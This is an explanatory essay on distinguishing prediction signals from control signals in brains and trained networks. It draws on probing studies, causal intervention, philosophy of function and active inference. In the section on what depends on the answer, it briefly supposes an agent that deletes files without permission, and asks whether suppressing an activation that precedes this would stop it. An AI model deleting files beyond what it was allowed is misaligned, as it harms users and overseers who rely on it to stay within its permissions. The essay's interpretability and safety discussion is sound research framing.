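# Telling predictions apart from control signals inside a learned system

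## Why a signal that matches the future may be a prediction or a control signal

Brains and trained neural networks contain internal signals that match later events, such as a hand closing on a cup. A signal here is any internal quantity that varies, such as the firing rate of a nerve cell or the activations of a network, which are the numbers it computes at one layer and position while processing an input. A signal that matches a later event may be a prediction or a control signal. The function of a prediction is to match the event, and the system revises it if the event turns out differently. The function of a control signal, usually called a "command" in research on movement, is to bring the event about, and it stays in place while action removes the mismatch. Neuroscientists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what makes a signal one or the other and how to find out which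 it is.

A small experiment in *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability* (Hayes, 2026) shows how the question arises. Hayes trained neural networks to forage on a simulated seven-by-seven grid with three pieces of food and three threats. The agents never see the whole grid. They receive noisy bearings to the nearest food and nearest threat, their own energy level, the time elapsed and a contact signal when they stand on food. Hayes then trained probes, small models that read a property off a network's activations. The probes had to tell from an agent's internal state at one moment whether the agent would reach food, eat successfully or run into a threat within the next five steps.

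They managed this a little better than chance. On a measure called ROC-AUC the scores were 0.602 for contact with food, 0.648 for eating and 0.577 for threats. The measure gives the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen moment that did precede the event above one that did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. (Whether the agent was low on energy at that very moment was far easier to read, at 0.914.)

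The score of 0.648 for eating could arise in several ways. The network may estimate that a meal is close. The probe may have found the state that drives the agent toward food and makes it eat. Or a food cue two steps earlier may have left a mark on the internal state and separately set off the approach. The score would be the same in each case, and even a score of 0.95 wouldn't settle the question. Signals on the action side can support forecasts too. In Hayes's data, a probe predicted complete success in the task with a score of 0.791 from the networks' output stage, which chooses the next move.

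### Observing a signal and setting it

Suppose two rooms are both at 21 degrees. The first is heated by a boiler elsewhere in the building. A small program in that room, the forecaster, reads the temperatures of the boiler's pipe and the room, and stores an estimate of how warm the room will be in an hour, which is 21. In the second room, a thermostat also stores the value 21, but as a set point, the value a controller works to keep a quantity at. Someone who logged both numbers and both room temperatures through a week of steady weather would find that each number closely matched its room's temperature, and couldn't tell from the logs which number was the prediction.

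Let S stand for "the stored value is 21" and E for "the room is at 21 an hour later". P(E | S) is the probability of E on the occasions when S holds, which is P(E & S) divided by P(S). The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation P(E | do(S)) for the probability of E when someone sets the value to 21, whatever it would otherwise have been. Observing a value gives information about its causes, whereas setting it overrides its usual causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) gives the standard example. The mercury in a barometer drops before a storm because falling air pressure causes both, so pushing the mercury down by hand does not cause a storm.

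So the same correlation can come from S causing E, as with the thermostat, or from a common cause that drives both, as with the boiler. Some invented figures show how far apart the two probabilities can lie in the boiler's case. Say the boiler runs on half of all days. On those days the forecaster stores 21 nine times in ten and the room reaches 21 eight times in ten. On the other days each happens one time in ten, and nothing else connects the two. Then

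P(E | S) = (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5 = 0.73

while on days when the forecaster stores some other number the room reaches 21 only 17% of the time. The stored value looks like a powerful influence. To find P(E | do(S)), keep the boiler's own frequency and cut the link from the boiler to the forecaster:

P(E | do(S)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45

That is simply the share of all days on which the room reaches 21. Writing the number into the forecaster does nothing.

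Both patterns can also hold at once. Suppose the forecaster's display is in the corridor, and people who see 21 on it come in to work and warm the room with their bodies. When the display shows 21, the room now reaches that temperature on 90% of days with the boiler running and 30% of days without it. P(E | S) rises to 0.84 and P(E | do(S)) to 0.60, compared with 0.45 when someone sets any other value. An observer who only compared days would attribute a difference of 67 percentage points to the display, although its real effect is 15 points.

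Recording the right variables can sometimes replace the experiment. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) states that, for models that predict the results of an agent's actions, the two probabilities are equal when the model takes in the full state together with the action and nothing unobserved influences both the action and the outcome. In the building, a log of the boiler would be enough if there were no other common cause, since one could compare boiler days only with other boiler days. But the absence of other common causes is itself a causal assumption, which the log cannot establish. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a note on Pearl's framework, gives the general rule that statistical data alone cannot answer questions about interventions. For example, a shop cannot tell from sales records at today's price what will happen if it doubles the price. A probe usually reads only one part of a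 network, so it can easily miss a common cause elsewhere in the network.

### Pushing the signal and pushing the world

If we change the stored value in each room from 21 to 23, the thermostat's heater comes on and its room warms to 23. The temperature in the forecaster's room doesn't change, and at the next update the program replaces the 23 with a value near 21. Researchers call this an intervention, meaning that they change an internal signal from outside and observe what follows.

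If we put both values back to 21 and open a window in each room, the forecaster's room cools and the forecaster's value falls too, perhaps to 17. The thermostat's value stays at 21, and the heating increases.

The two basic tests, pushing the signal and pushing the world, bear on direction of fit, which is which side is supposed to change when a signal and the world disagree. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) uses the term to separate belief-like states, which ought to adjust to the world, from desire-like states, to which the world ought to adjust. Theories of function address what could justify an "ought" for a nerve cell or a thermostat.

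The thermostat's behaviour follows from a little algebra. Marken, in *The Study of Living Control Systems*, describes a controller by two relations that hold simultaneously: its output is proportional to the gap between the set point and what it perceives, and what it perceives depends on that output plus outside disturbances. Call the set point r, the room's temperature T, and the temperature the room would have without heating d. The loop gain G measures how strongly the loop amplifies a gap. In simplified form,

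T = G(r − T) + d, and therefore T = (Gr + d) / (1 + G)

With r at 21, a gain of 99 and an unheated temperature of 11 degrees, the room settles at 20.9, of which the heater supplies 9.9. If an open window lowers the unheated temperature by ten degrees, to 1, the room cools by only a tenth of a degree, to 20.8, while the heater's share doubles to 19.8. Raising r to 23 with the window shut, however, warms the room to about 22.9. A probe trained only on observations can't learn to detect a set point that never varies, even though the set point controls the heater.

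Marken finds an early version of the second test in William James, who in 1890 compared iron filings moving toward a magnet with Romeo moving toward Juliet. Both seem to be after something, but the filings stop if a card is placed between them and the magnet, while Romeo finds a way past a wall in front of him.

Neither test is reliable on its own. The corridor display would look like a control signal in the first test, because setting it to 21 does make a warm room more likely. But its number falls when someone opens the window. The display is a self-fulfilling prediction, one that comes true because it was made, and no part of the forecaster acts to keep the room at the displayed value. The thermostat has a reading from its own thermometer as well as a set point, and both are normally close to 21. If someone warms the sensor with a hand until it reads 23, the heater shuts off and the room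 gets colder. Changing the reading therefore moves the room's temperature away from the new reading, and opening a window lowers the reading. The reading is a measurement inside a controller, but a researcher who found only that it affects the room could easily mistake it for the set point.

For the foraging agents, pushing the signal would mean shifting the internal state in the direction that the probe reads as "about to eat" and watching whether the agent heads for food. Pushing the world would mean moving the food at the last moment. The decoded signal might then drop at once, or stay up while the agent changed course. (Even a drop would need some interpretation, since an agent may abandon a goal that has moved out of reach.)

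Hayes intervened more bluntly, by disabling whole mechanisms in the trained agents. Some agents use spiking neurons, which carry information from step to step in a slowly fading internal charge. Removing that persistence lowered the rate of complete, safe and efficient success by 0.447 on average, but lowered the probes' scores for coming events by only about 0.02. Erasing a decaying record of recent cues, which the agents receive as extra input, lowered success by 0.313 and the event scores by 0.091. These mechanisms clearly affect behaviour, but it is still unknown whether the decoded eating signal does, because no perturbation changed it alone. A probe's score also does not measure how well the agent is doing. Hayes points out that a damaged agent can become easier to predict because it starts failing in the same way every time.

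### What depends on the answer

Interpretability research relies heavily on probes to study what goes on inside trained networks. A successful probe shows that a property can be decoded from the activations, whether or not the network uses it. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) makes this distinction for networks that simulate an environment, and treats interventions as the more direct test of function. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) raises a similar doubt about stories written by language models, where decodable information about a later event may reflect anticipation or may just be useful for the words the model is predicting now.

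In a well-known experiment, a network learned a board game from lists of moves, and researchers used a probe to read the positions of the pieces from its activations. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) recounts that they then altered this internal board without changing the list of moves, and the moves that the network predicted as legal changed to fit the altered position. This is strong evidence that the network uses the signal to predict, but nothing in the experiment suggests that the network works to keep any real board in that state. Showing that a signal affects a network's output is therefore not enough to show that it is a control signal for the event it matches.

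Researchers tend to call a signal a control signal before they have such evidence. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied language-model agents whose record of past steps grows too long to be practical. A separate language model marked the moments when an agent needed to condense that record or recall something from it. Probes on the activations just before the next action identified these moments with scores of 0.831 and 0.765, compared with 0.758 and 0.549 for simple facts about the interaction, such as its length. The title calls these states control signals, but the text more accurately describes the claims as "predictive rather than causal". The researchers then built a system in which a probe reading of this kind triggers the condensing. The reading became part of a control mechanism in that system because they had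 connected it to the condensing step.

Suppose a developer finds an activation pattern that regularly comes before an agent deletes files without permission. If the pattern is a control signal, suppressing it may prevent the deletions. Suppressing a prediction, however, may remove a useful warning without changing the deletions. A good forecasting record also cannot establish that a whole system is safe because it only predicts events and has no part in steering them. A successful controller has a good record too. For example, the thermostat's setting of 21 accurately forecasts the room's temperature because the thermostat brings the room to that temperature.

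There are five main views about what makes a signal a prediction or a control signal. One is that it depends on what the signal is for in the system that produces and uses it. Another comes from active inference, a theory of brain function. *Predictions not commands* (Adams, Shipp and Friston, 2012) proposes that the signals descending to the muscles are predictions, which reflexes fulfil rather than correct. Critics such as Yon and colleagues answer that a single state cannot be both a belief and a desire, so the two must be separate. Speech researchers still debate this objection, in work such as *Active inference and speech motor control*. Many interpretability researchers alter the signal and see what changes. Some safety researchers look at training history and ask whether the effects of a system's outputs ever influenced which system the training process selected.

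## The view that a signal's function decides

*Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) retells a 1957 example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which the same grocery list can be used as a shopping list or as an inventory of what is already in the bag. If the list includes butter but the bag has none, a shopper should go back for the butter, while someone taking inventory should cross butter off the list.

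A shopping list and a record of what a shopper bought can contain the same words. If the list doesn't match what is in the bag, which of the two should change depends on what the list is for. Examining the paper wouldn't settle this, and neither would counting how often such lists match such bags. The function view extends this to signals in brains and networks, so whether a signal is a prediction or a control signal depends on what it is for. But nobody assigned nerve cells their functions, so the view needs an account of function that doesn't rest on anyone's intentions.

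In 1987 the philosopher Michael Smith tried to explain direction of fit using only dispositions, meaning what a state tends to do under given conditions. On his account, a belief that p tends to disappear when the person has a perception that not-p. A desire that p tends to persist despite that perception and disposes the person to bring p about. By this standard, the thermostat's 21 is like a desire and the forecaster's 21 is like a belief.

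One difficulty is that a perception is also a state that ought to match the world, so the account uses the notion it was meant to explain. Faults are a bigger problem. Suppose a bug stops the forecaster from updating, and its output stays at 21 while the room freezes. The number no longer changes with the evidence, yet the natural description is that a prediction has gone wrong. If a wire to the heater breaks, the thermostat's 21 no longer tends to cause anything, but it is still the temperature that the thermostat should be keeping. Something can fail to perform its function only if having the function is different from being able to perform it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives a medical example: a damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it can't secrete any.

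According to the etiological theory of function, history can supply that difference, because a trait's function is the effect for which selection kept traits of its type. Millikan calls this the trait's proper function. A trait may rarely perform its proper function. Most blinks keep nothing out of the eye, but animals still have the reflex because a few do. Many philosophers also count learning as a kind of selection, so the theory could apply to trained networks. Theories that use such functions to explain what a state is about are called teleosemantics.

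### Producers and consumers

Millikan places every representation between a producer that makes it and a consumer that responds to it. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. Here the producer and the consumers are whole animals. Inside a frog, the producer is the visual system and the consumer is the mechanism that shoots out the tongue.

Millikan defines the two directions of fit asymmetrically. A directive representation has the proper function of guiding its consumer to produce the condition it represents. Desires are directive, since they were worth having only because they sometimes led to their own fulfilment, though most may never do so. A descriptive representation is one that must be true for its consumer to succeed in the normal way. In her example, a belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet may help its owner keep dry or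 work out whether Susan returned the umbrella. These uses have little in common except that the umbrella must be there for each to work as it should.

This view correctly counts the thermostat's 21 as a control signal and the forecaster's 21 as a prediction. The heating mechanism uses the thermostat's 21, and its job is to bring the room to 21 degrees. An office worker who uses the forecaster's 21 to choose a jumper will be comfortable only if the room reaches 21. A bug or a broken wire doesn't change what either signal is for.

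### "The state is A" and "do A"

The two functions are harder to distinguish in very simple systems. The philosopher David Lewis introduced signalling games in 1969 to explain how signals can acquire meaning by convention. *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* (Huttegger, 2007) starts from the smallest version. A sender sees which of two equally likely states holds, A or B, and sends one of two signals. A receiver sees only the signal and picks one of two acts. Both get a payoff of 1 if the act suits the state and 0 otherwise.

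Each player has four strategies, and two of the sixteen combinations succeed every time. In one, the sender uses signal 1 for state A and signal 2 for state B, and the receiver acts accordingly. In the other, the signals are swapped. If the sender ignores the state or the receiver ignores the signal, the average success rate falls to 1/2.

Suppose a population has settled on signal 1 for state A. We could translate the signal as "the state is A" or as "do the act that suits A". Both translations fit every round, because the signal is perfectly correlated with both the state and the act, and the payoff depends only on whether those two match. The signal's history doesn't favour either translation, because the signal spread through successes that required it both to track the state and to prompt the act.

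Lewis suggested that when a signal could equally be an indicative or an imperative, deliberation could decide which it is. Huttegger develops this idea, counting any processing of information that leads to an output as deliberation, so even a cell can deliberate. A signal is an imperative if the sender works out what is needed and the receiver simply acts, and an indicative if the receiver has to work out what to do. Vervet monkeys run straight up a tree when they hear the alarm call for a leopard, but stand on their hind legs and look around when they hear the call for a snake. The leopard call is therefore more like an order and the snake call more like a report. California ground squirrels usually give one call for birds of prey and another for predators on the ground, but they sometimes give the "bird" call for a ground predator that is already close and the "ground" call for a distant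 bird. Huttegger finds it easier to understand the "bird" call as an urgent order to hide and the "ground" call as a report that something is approaching.

He then builds deliberation into the game. In state A the sender must deliberate and the receiver must not, in state B the roles are reversed, and a pair that gets this wrong earns nothing. Each player now has 16 strategies. There are 54 combinations of strategies in which neither player can gain by switching alone, but only two in which a player who switched alone would always lose. Every simulated population ended up at one of those two, about half at each, and in both, one signal works as an order and the other as a report. In a more forgiving version, where some badly coordinated pairs still earn half the payoff, roughly 80% of populations reached one of the two. In the others, the same player always deliberated.

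So selection can produce separate orders and reports in situations that already favor them. The distinction fades as the penalty for deliberating in the wrong place shrinks, and with no penalty the situation is the same as in Lewis's game. The criterion also fits controllers badly. A thermostat's heating mechanism compares the set point with the thermometer's reading and works out how much heat to supply. Taken literally, this is deliberation by the receiver, which under the criterion is a reason to call the set point a report.

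### Signals that describe and direct at once

Millikan accepts that some signals do both jobs. She calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. A hen's food call directs her chicks to come and eat, and it also describes where the food is, because coming is useful only if there is food there. The chicks come without first having to reason from a belief about food and a desire to eat. Millikan thinks signals of this type are more primitive than pure descriptions and pure directives, since a bare fact is useless to an animal that can't combine it with a goal.

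Human intentions are probably another example, in her view. If I intend to take the train on Friday, my intention guides me to the station, and I can also make other plans around it as a fact about Friday. Storing a separate belief about the same future would waste space in the brain. Unlike the hen's call, which describes one thing and directs another, an intention describes and directs the same event. If she is right, one signal can be both a prediction and a control signal for the same event, and we can't use the two rooms to work out what should happen when the train is cancelled. I may look for a bus, or I may give up and expect to stay at home.

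Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, objects that this category would take in everything. His argument runs as follows.

1. A signal R is a representation only if it stands between a producer and a consumer with the right functions.
2. The consumer has the function of producing some effect E, and R is supposed to get it to do so.
3. Some state of affairs S explains why producing E has been useful, and R describes S.
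4. If R directs whatever it is supposed to make its consumer do, then R directs E.

It follows that every representation must both describe and direct, so pure predictions and pure control signals could not exist. But pushmi-pullyu representations were appealing partly because they might explain how purely descriptive and purely directive representations arose.

One could deny the second step by saying that R only has to help its consumer and isn't supposed to produce any particular effect. Artiga answers that helping a consumer just means contributing to its functions. A more popular reply is that only signals with a nearly automatic response direct anything, so the umbrella belief, which has no fixed use, would be a pure description. Against this, Artiga imagines beavers that respond to a tail slap in many ways, some fleeing, some hiding and some going to guard the burrow. The slap still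 describes danger, but only because danger made all of these responses worthwhile, so there is still a set of responses, however broad, that the slap is supposed to produce. He also thinks that confining directive content to "basic" representations doesn't help unless someone can name an objective property that sets these apart and explains why their content should be different. Millikan has since replied that he misunderstands her theory and leaves out parts of it that would block the conclusion.

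Even if Artiga is right about teleosemantics, I doubt... the distinction between predictions and control signals suffers much.

A signal may direct one thing while it predicts another. The forecaster's figure of 21 degrees may be supposed to make office workers leave their coats at home, but it is still a prediction of the temperature because it is not supposed to warm the room. We therefore have to ask whether a signal predicts or directs one particular event.

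### Reaching an outcome by different routes

Some signals shape behaviour without representing anything. The heart's contractions distribute oxygen around the body, but it would be odd to say they tell the blood to do so. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, calls such states triggers. Her other example is a motoneuron in the spinal cord, which makes a muscle contract when it fires. She doesn't think the firing represents the command "contract".

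On her account, a directive state represents an outcome if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to that outcome and could do so through different behaviours. The contribution is specific, roughly, if fine-grained changes in the state cause fine-grained changes in the outcome. This rules out the states of the cerebellum that keep a person balanced, because they contribute to many other actions as much as to throwing a ball. A state of the premotor cortex that leads a monkey to grasp qualifies if it could produce the grasp with different fingers or from different starting positions. It need not ever have done so, as long as it would produce the grasp in another way after an injury, for example.

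Ward's criterion seems to conflict with the tradition that Huttegger follows, in which a signal is imperative if it is tightly linked to behaviour. She replies that its followers assume that a signal represents something and ask only what kind of content it has. The conflict also disappears if the signal is tightly linked to an outcome, which different movements can produce.

The weak point is how to count behaviours. A heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute, and if those are two behaviours, the heart represents circulation after all. Ward considers letting the purpose of the explanation decide, but concedes that this makes representation relative to what researchers want to explain. She also considers counting only differences that matter to the consumer, which she concedes may be circular.

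An ordinary thermostat probably fails Ward's test, since it can warm the room only by running the heater. A thermostat that could also close the windows or draw the blinds would be more likely to pass. The set point is a control signal in both cases, so a control signal need not represent what it brings about. Ward's account is also causal, and is based on what a state can do rather than what selection favoured. She notes that a teleosemanticist could adapt it by requiring the state to have the function of bringing about the outcome.

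### Which side training adjusts

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, holds a version of the function view in which a symbol means whatever an optimisation process has adjusted it to reflect accurately. Correlation can't distinguish a map from its territory, because the map carries exactly as much information about the land as the land carries about the map. The fit between them can also be improved by redrawing the map or by digging up the land. For Demski, the map is whichever side the process adjusts to improve the fit. A liar chooses words for their effect on the audience, not to fit the facts as an honest speaker does, so the lie gets its meaning only from the wider community, whose members do try to use words accurately.

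Training a network to forecast fits this description well, as long as the forecasts don't alter the events they predict. (Consequence-invariant training aims to keep any such alterations from influencing the choice of predictor.) Training by reward is more complicated because it can produce both predictions and control signals in the same network.

Actor-critic learning, a standard method of this kind, has two parts. The critic estimates V(s), the total future reward to expect from a situation s, with later rewards counting for less. The actor is a policy, a rule that selects actions. Suppose the critic's estimate for the present situation is 2. The agent acts, receives a reward r of 1 and lands in a new situation s′, for which the estimate is 3. With a discount factor of 0.9 for rewards one step later, the prediction error is

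δ = r + 0.9 × V(s′) − V(s) = 1 + 2.7 − 2 = 1.7

Things have gone better than the critic estimated. At a learning rate of 0.1, it revises its estimate:

V(s) ← 2 + 0.1 × 1.7 = 2.17

The actor uses the same 1.7 to make the action it just took more likely. Suppose it chose between two actions with equal scores, using softmax to turn scores into probabilities. At the same learning rate, the chosen action's score rises by 0.1 × 1.7 × 0.5 = 0.085 and the other's falls by the same amount. The probability of the chosen action goes from 50% to about 54%.

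The same error therefore adjusts the critic to predict outcomes more accurately and the actor to produce better ones. If the new situation had been worth 0, the error would have been −1. The critic would have lowered its estimate to 1.9, and the actor would have become less likely to repeat the action. Neither update is designed to make the old estimate of 2 come true.

Actor-critic learning differs here from active inference, in which action can fulfil a prediction. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* (Pain and Mann, 2024) gives a functional account of the wider family of theories that includes active inference. On their account, a prediction represents a state of the world, and a prediction error represents the gap between the two. The system can close the gap by revising its hypothesis or by acting. You can't tell which from the error alone, so a functional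 account has to look at what the rest of the system does with it.

In the actor-critic example, the two functions are clearly separate only at the outputs. Engineers often let the actor and the critic share their early layers, so both updates adjust the same weights. An activation in those layers may result from training for both functions.

### Reused signals, unclear functions and hidden histories

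Penguins' flippers evolved from forelimbs that selection once favoured for flight, but flippers aren't for flying. Many philosophers therefore define function by recent selection, as does *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*. Language models raise the same issue, because developers first train them to predict text and then fine-tune them to give answers that people prefer. A feature that arose because it helped predict angry replies might later help a model avoid writing them.

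If fine-tuning preserved the feature because of its new effect, the recent-history theory implies that the feature's function has changed. But fine-tuning might alter only the later layers that use the feature. A theory that emphasises consumers would then favour the new function, while one based only on how the producer arose would favour the old one. Engineers can also give a signal a new function by design, without training, as Wang and colleagues did with their probe's reading.

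Even a signal with a single, stable history may have no determinate function. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down to sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. In that case the magnets have failed if their function is to indicate that sediment, but have worked correctly if it is to indicate magnetic north. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that selection favoured both functions, because the magnets indicate the sediment by indicating north.

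On Millikan's theory, the consumer's needs settle some of these cases. A frog's tongue mechanism has the job of feeding the frog, so the signal that triggers it means food, not a small dark moving thing. The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented a creature, the kimu, to show a problem with this view. A mutation makes kimu enjoy the sight of red, so they climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise and thereby avoid the predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state that red produces in them is about the absence of predators, although nothing in a kimu's brain responds to predators.

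A language model's training objective leaves at least as much open about what its internal signals do. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) warn against inferring how a system works from its training goal. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet people track the truth about many things because doing so helped their ancestors reproduce. Similarly, a network trained only to predict the next word may contain signals with different functions. Herrmann and Levinstein propose identifying belief-like states by their accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, all of which researchers can look for in the trained network.

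Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, bases content on future learning instead. A representation in a predictive learning system is about whatever the system, by correcting its errors, tends to make it track better. Suppose a bird snaps at small dark specks and gradually learns from its bad mouthfuls to pick out flies. On this view, its signal was about flies even while it was still making mistakes. The proposal suits systems that keep learning. For a network whose weights no longer change, one would have to ask what further training would do, and different training would give different answers.

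Finally, the history may be unavailable. Teleosemantics generally allows the states of two physically identical systems to be about different things if the systems have different histories. Anyone can download the weights of many current networks, but often without the training data or a full account of the fine-tuning. On a strictly historical theory, a researcher who has only the weights would then lack the facts that decide what a signal is. Biologists often face a similar gap and infer what an organ is for from what it does now and how well its structure suits the task, and researchers can do the same with a network. A state that persists when it doesn't match the world, and that works through a new route when the old one is blocked, is unlikely to have arisen by accident.

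A complete training log could show every change to every weight, but it would not be enough to identify a signal's function. That depends on which of the signal's effects made those changes reduce the error. To find out, someone would have to go back to the network at earlier stages, alter the signal and see whether the error rose.

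## The view that motor commands are predictions

When a person reaches for a cup, signals travel from the motor cortex down the spinal cord and the arm moves. These are control signals on the function view. Supporters of active inference instead describe them as predictions of what the person will feel as the arm moves. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues reached this position by extending predictive coding, an account of perception, to movement.

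### Predictive coding

In the nineteenth century Hermann von Helmholtz noted that the signals from the eye are much poorer than what we see. A small object nearby and a large one far away can cast the same image on the retina. The brain therefore has to infer the cause, using assumptions such as the constancy of an object's size as it moves away. This requires a generative model, a probabilistic description of how hidden causes produce sensory data (Parr and Friston, 2018, *The Anatomy of Inference*). Such a model can predict new data from supposed causes or infer the causes of data already received.

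In predictive coding the model has many levels. Adams and colleagues give the example of reading, where the meaning of a phrase predicts words, the words predict letters and the letters predict edges. Each level sends its predictions to the level below, where they cancel the activity they match. Only the difference, the prediction error, goes back up, and the higher level uses it to correct its estimate. Someone who expects "cat" but reads "car" gets an error at the last letter and revises the word. These signals are predictions in the full sense because they change when they are wrong.

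Friston places this view within the broader free energy principle. An animal can survive only in a narrow range of conditions, so it has to avoid sensations that would be very improbable for an animal of its kind. It can't calculate that improbability directly, but it can reduce free energy, a quantity that is never smaller than the improbability (measured as negative log probability). Under some simplifying assumptions, free energy amounts to prediction error. An animal can reduce that error by revising its predictions or by acting to change its sensations, and active inference covers both.

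### Leaving the movement to reflexes

The account of movement starts from the reflex that doctors test by tapping the tendon below the knee. The tap stretches a muscle, sensors in the muscle signal the stretch, and motor neurons in the spinal cord make the muscle contract until the sensors return to their earlier state. According to Adams and colleagues, these motor neurons respond to the difference between the signal from the sensors and a prediction from the cortex. A tap creates this difference by changing the sensory signal, but the cortex can cause the same contraction by changing the prediction.

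Vance (2017) criticises the theory in *Action Prevents Error* but clearly describes how it explains reaching for a cup. The intention is a pattern of activity high in the motor hierarchy. Lower levels turn it into predictions of the proprioceptive sensations that the muscles and joints would produce if the arm were already reaching. The arm is still resting on the table, so these predictions are false. The motor neurons send the mismatch to the muscles as a signal to contract, and the arm moves until the sensations match the predictions.

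In optimal control, the more common theory, the brain calculates the muscle commands that will achieve a goal while minimizing a cost function. This calculation requires an inverse model, which works backwards from the desired result to the muscle activity. It is hard because many combinations of muscle activity can put a hand in the same place. Active inference replaces the cost function with a prior belief about the path the hand will take, and leaves the last step to the spinal cord, where a simple rule connects each sensor with the muscle it sits in.

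People who have lost all feedback from the muscles of a limb are a difficult case for this mechanism, because they can still move the limb even though there is no feedback to compare the prediction with. Adams and colleagues answer that the whole prediction then acts as the error, so the motor neurons still fire. Vance accepts this but points out that the muscles should then receive very different signals from those in a healthy limb, where feedback cancels part of the prediction. Many of these patients are indeed clumsy. But Messier and colleagues, whose 2003 experiment Vance cites, found that one man could reach as accurately as healthy people with his eyes closed when he moved fast, though his errors were much larger at slow and natural speeds.

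His brain may have learned to send signals that suit a limb without feedback. But since no sensation arrives from the muscles, those signals would no longer predict any, and it is hard to see how they would differ from ordinary commands.

### The anatomical argument

Adams and colleagues base their main argument on the brain's wiring. In the visual system, forward connections run from areas near the eye to higher areas, and backward connections run the other way. Forward connections mostly end in the fourth of the cortex's six layers, keep to small patches and drive their targets, meaning they can make them fire. Backward connections avoid the fourth layer, spread widely and mostly modulate their targets, changing how strongly these respond to other input. In predictive coding, forward connections carry errors and backward connections carry predictions. Predictions need to modulate their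 targets because the causes of sensory input interact, as when one object hides part of another.

The motor cortex's descending connections should resemble backward connections in vision if they carry predictions, and forward connections if they carry commands that directly drive the muscles. Adams and colleagues reviewed decades of studies, mostly in monkeys, and found that the descending connections resemble backward connections on nearly every test.

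Some of the evidence is that the primary motor cortex's outgoing connections spread far more widely than its sensory inputs. Of 152 neurons there that responded when an experimenter moved a monkey's forelimb, 110 responded to only one joint, but stimulating a single site often activates muscles at both ends of the limb. Other evidence is that descending connections to the forelimb region of the primary motor cortex were more numerous than those from a sensory area, but weaker. In three monkeys, the premotor cortex, which is higher in the motor hierarchy, supplied 11–31% of the neurons projecting to this region, and the sensory area supplied only 1–17%. Yet stimulating the sensory area produced a response in 90% of the recorded motor neurons there, compared with 30% for the premotor cortex.

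The theory may also explain the old puzzle of why the fourth layer is faint or missing in the motor cortex. In sensory areas, that layer receives ascending errors. If reflexes cancel most motor errors in the spinal cord, few are left to send up to the cortex.

One anatomical test counts against this view. If descending motor connections carry predictions, they should start mainly in the deep layers, as backward connections in vision do, but they start largely in the upper layers, as ascending motor connections do. Adams and colleagues reply that, in studies that measured both, the share of upper-layer cells is still lower for descending connections than for ascending ones, although one later study of neighbouring motor areas found no such difference. They also admit that their evidence on where motor connections end comes from "an uncomfortably small number of reports".

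Clear evidence that the descending connections are of the driving, forward type would count against the theory. This test is less strict than it seems, because Adams and colleagues allow descending predictions to have some driving power as well. A second test rests on timing. Signals to the spinal cord have to anticipate future sensations, whereas signals to sensory areas have to explain sensations that were delayed on their way up. The cells in layer 5 of the motor cortex that send predictions to the spinal cord should therefore not also project to the sensorimotor cortex or to the part of the thalamus that serves movement. In 2012, Adams and colleagues knew of no finding that contradicted this.

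The anatomy may be evidence against muscle-by-muscle instructions, but it can't show whether the descending signal is a prediction or a set point. Adams and colleagues use "command" to mean an instruction to a muscle that takes no account of what other muscles are doing or where the limb is, and "prediction" to mean a signal that specifies the consequences of a movement. They cite experiments in which half a second of stimulation in the motor cortex moved a monkey's arm to a particular place from any starting position, although they note that such stimulation is unnatural and controversial. Even if the cortex does specify consequences, its signal could be a set point, since a thermostat's setting also specifies a consequence, the temperature of the room.

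### The equations for one joint

The simplest version of the theory needs only one joint. Suppose the system has a prior expectation that the elbow will be bent at 30 degrees, while the muscle sensors indicate 10. Call the prior m, the sensed angle s and the system's estimate x, which also serves as the prediction sent to the spinal cord. The prior and the sensation each have a precision, which is the inverse of the expected variance. Call these P and Q. If the errors follow bell curves, free energy reduces, apart from constants, to

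F = ½P(x − m)² + ½Q(s − x)²

*An active inference implementation of phototaxis* (2017) uses an expression of this kind for a simulated agent that moves in response to light, and Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *The free energy principle for action and perception*, work through the mathematics in full. Perception lowers F by changing x, and action lowers it by changing s. Before the arm moves, only x can change, and F is smallest at

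x = (Pm + Qs) / (P + Q)

The estimate is an average of the prior and the sensation, weighted by precision. If the prior has nine times the precision of the sensation, the estimate settles at (9 × 30 + 1 × 10) / 10 = 28 degrees. If we reverse the weights, it settles at 12. (Nine times the precision means a third of the standard deviation, for example an uncertainty of 1 degree instead of 3.)

In the first case, an error of 18 degrees remains between the estimate and the joint. If the reflex moves the joint at a speed proportional to that error, then by the time the joint reaches 20 degrees, the estimate has risen to 29 and the error has halved to 9. The error is gone when the joint reaches 30. With the weights reversed, the error starts at only 2 degrees and falls to 1 when the joint reaches 20. The joint still ends at 30, but it moves at a ninth of the speed.

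Both joints reach 30 degrees because the prior stays fixed. Now suppose that the prior also moves toward the estimate, closing its gap at the same rate as the joint closes its own. In the first case, the joint rises from 10 to 28 degrees while the prior falls from 30 to 28. In the second, the joint rises by only 2 degrees and the prior falls by 18, so they meet at 12. The ratio of the precisions now determines how much the world changes and how much the prior changes, so direction of fit becomes a matter of degree.

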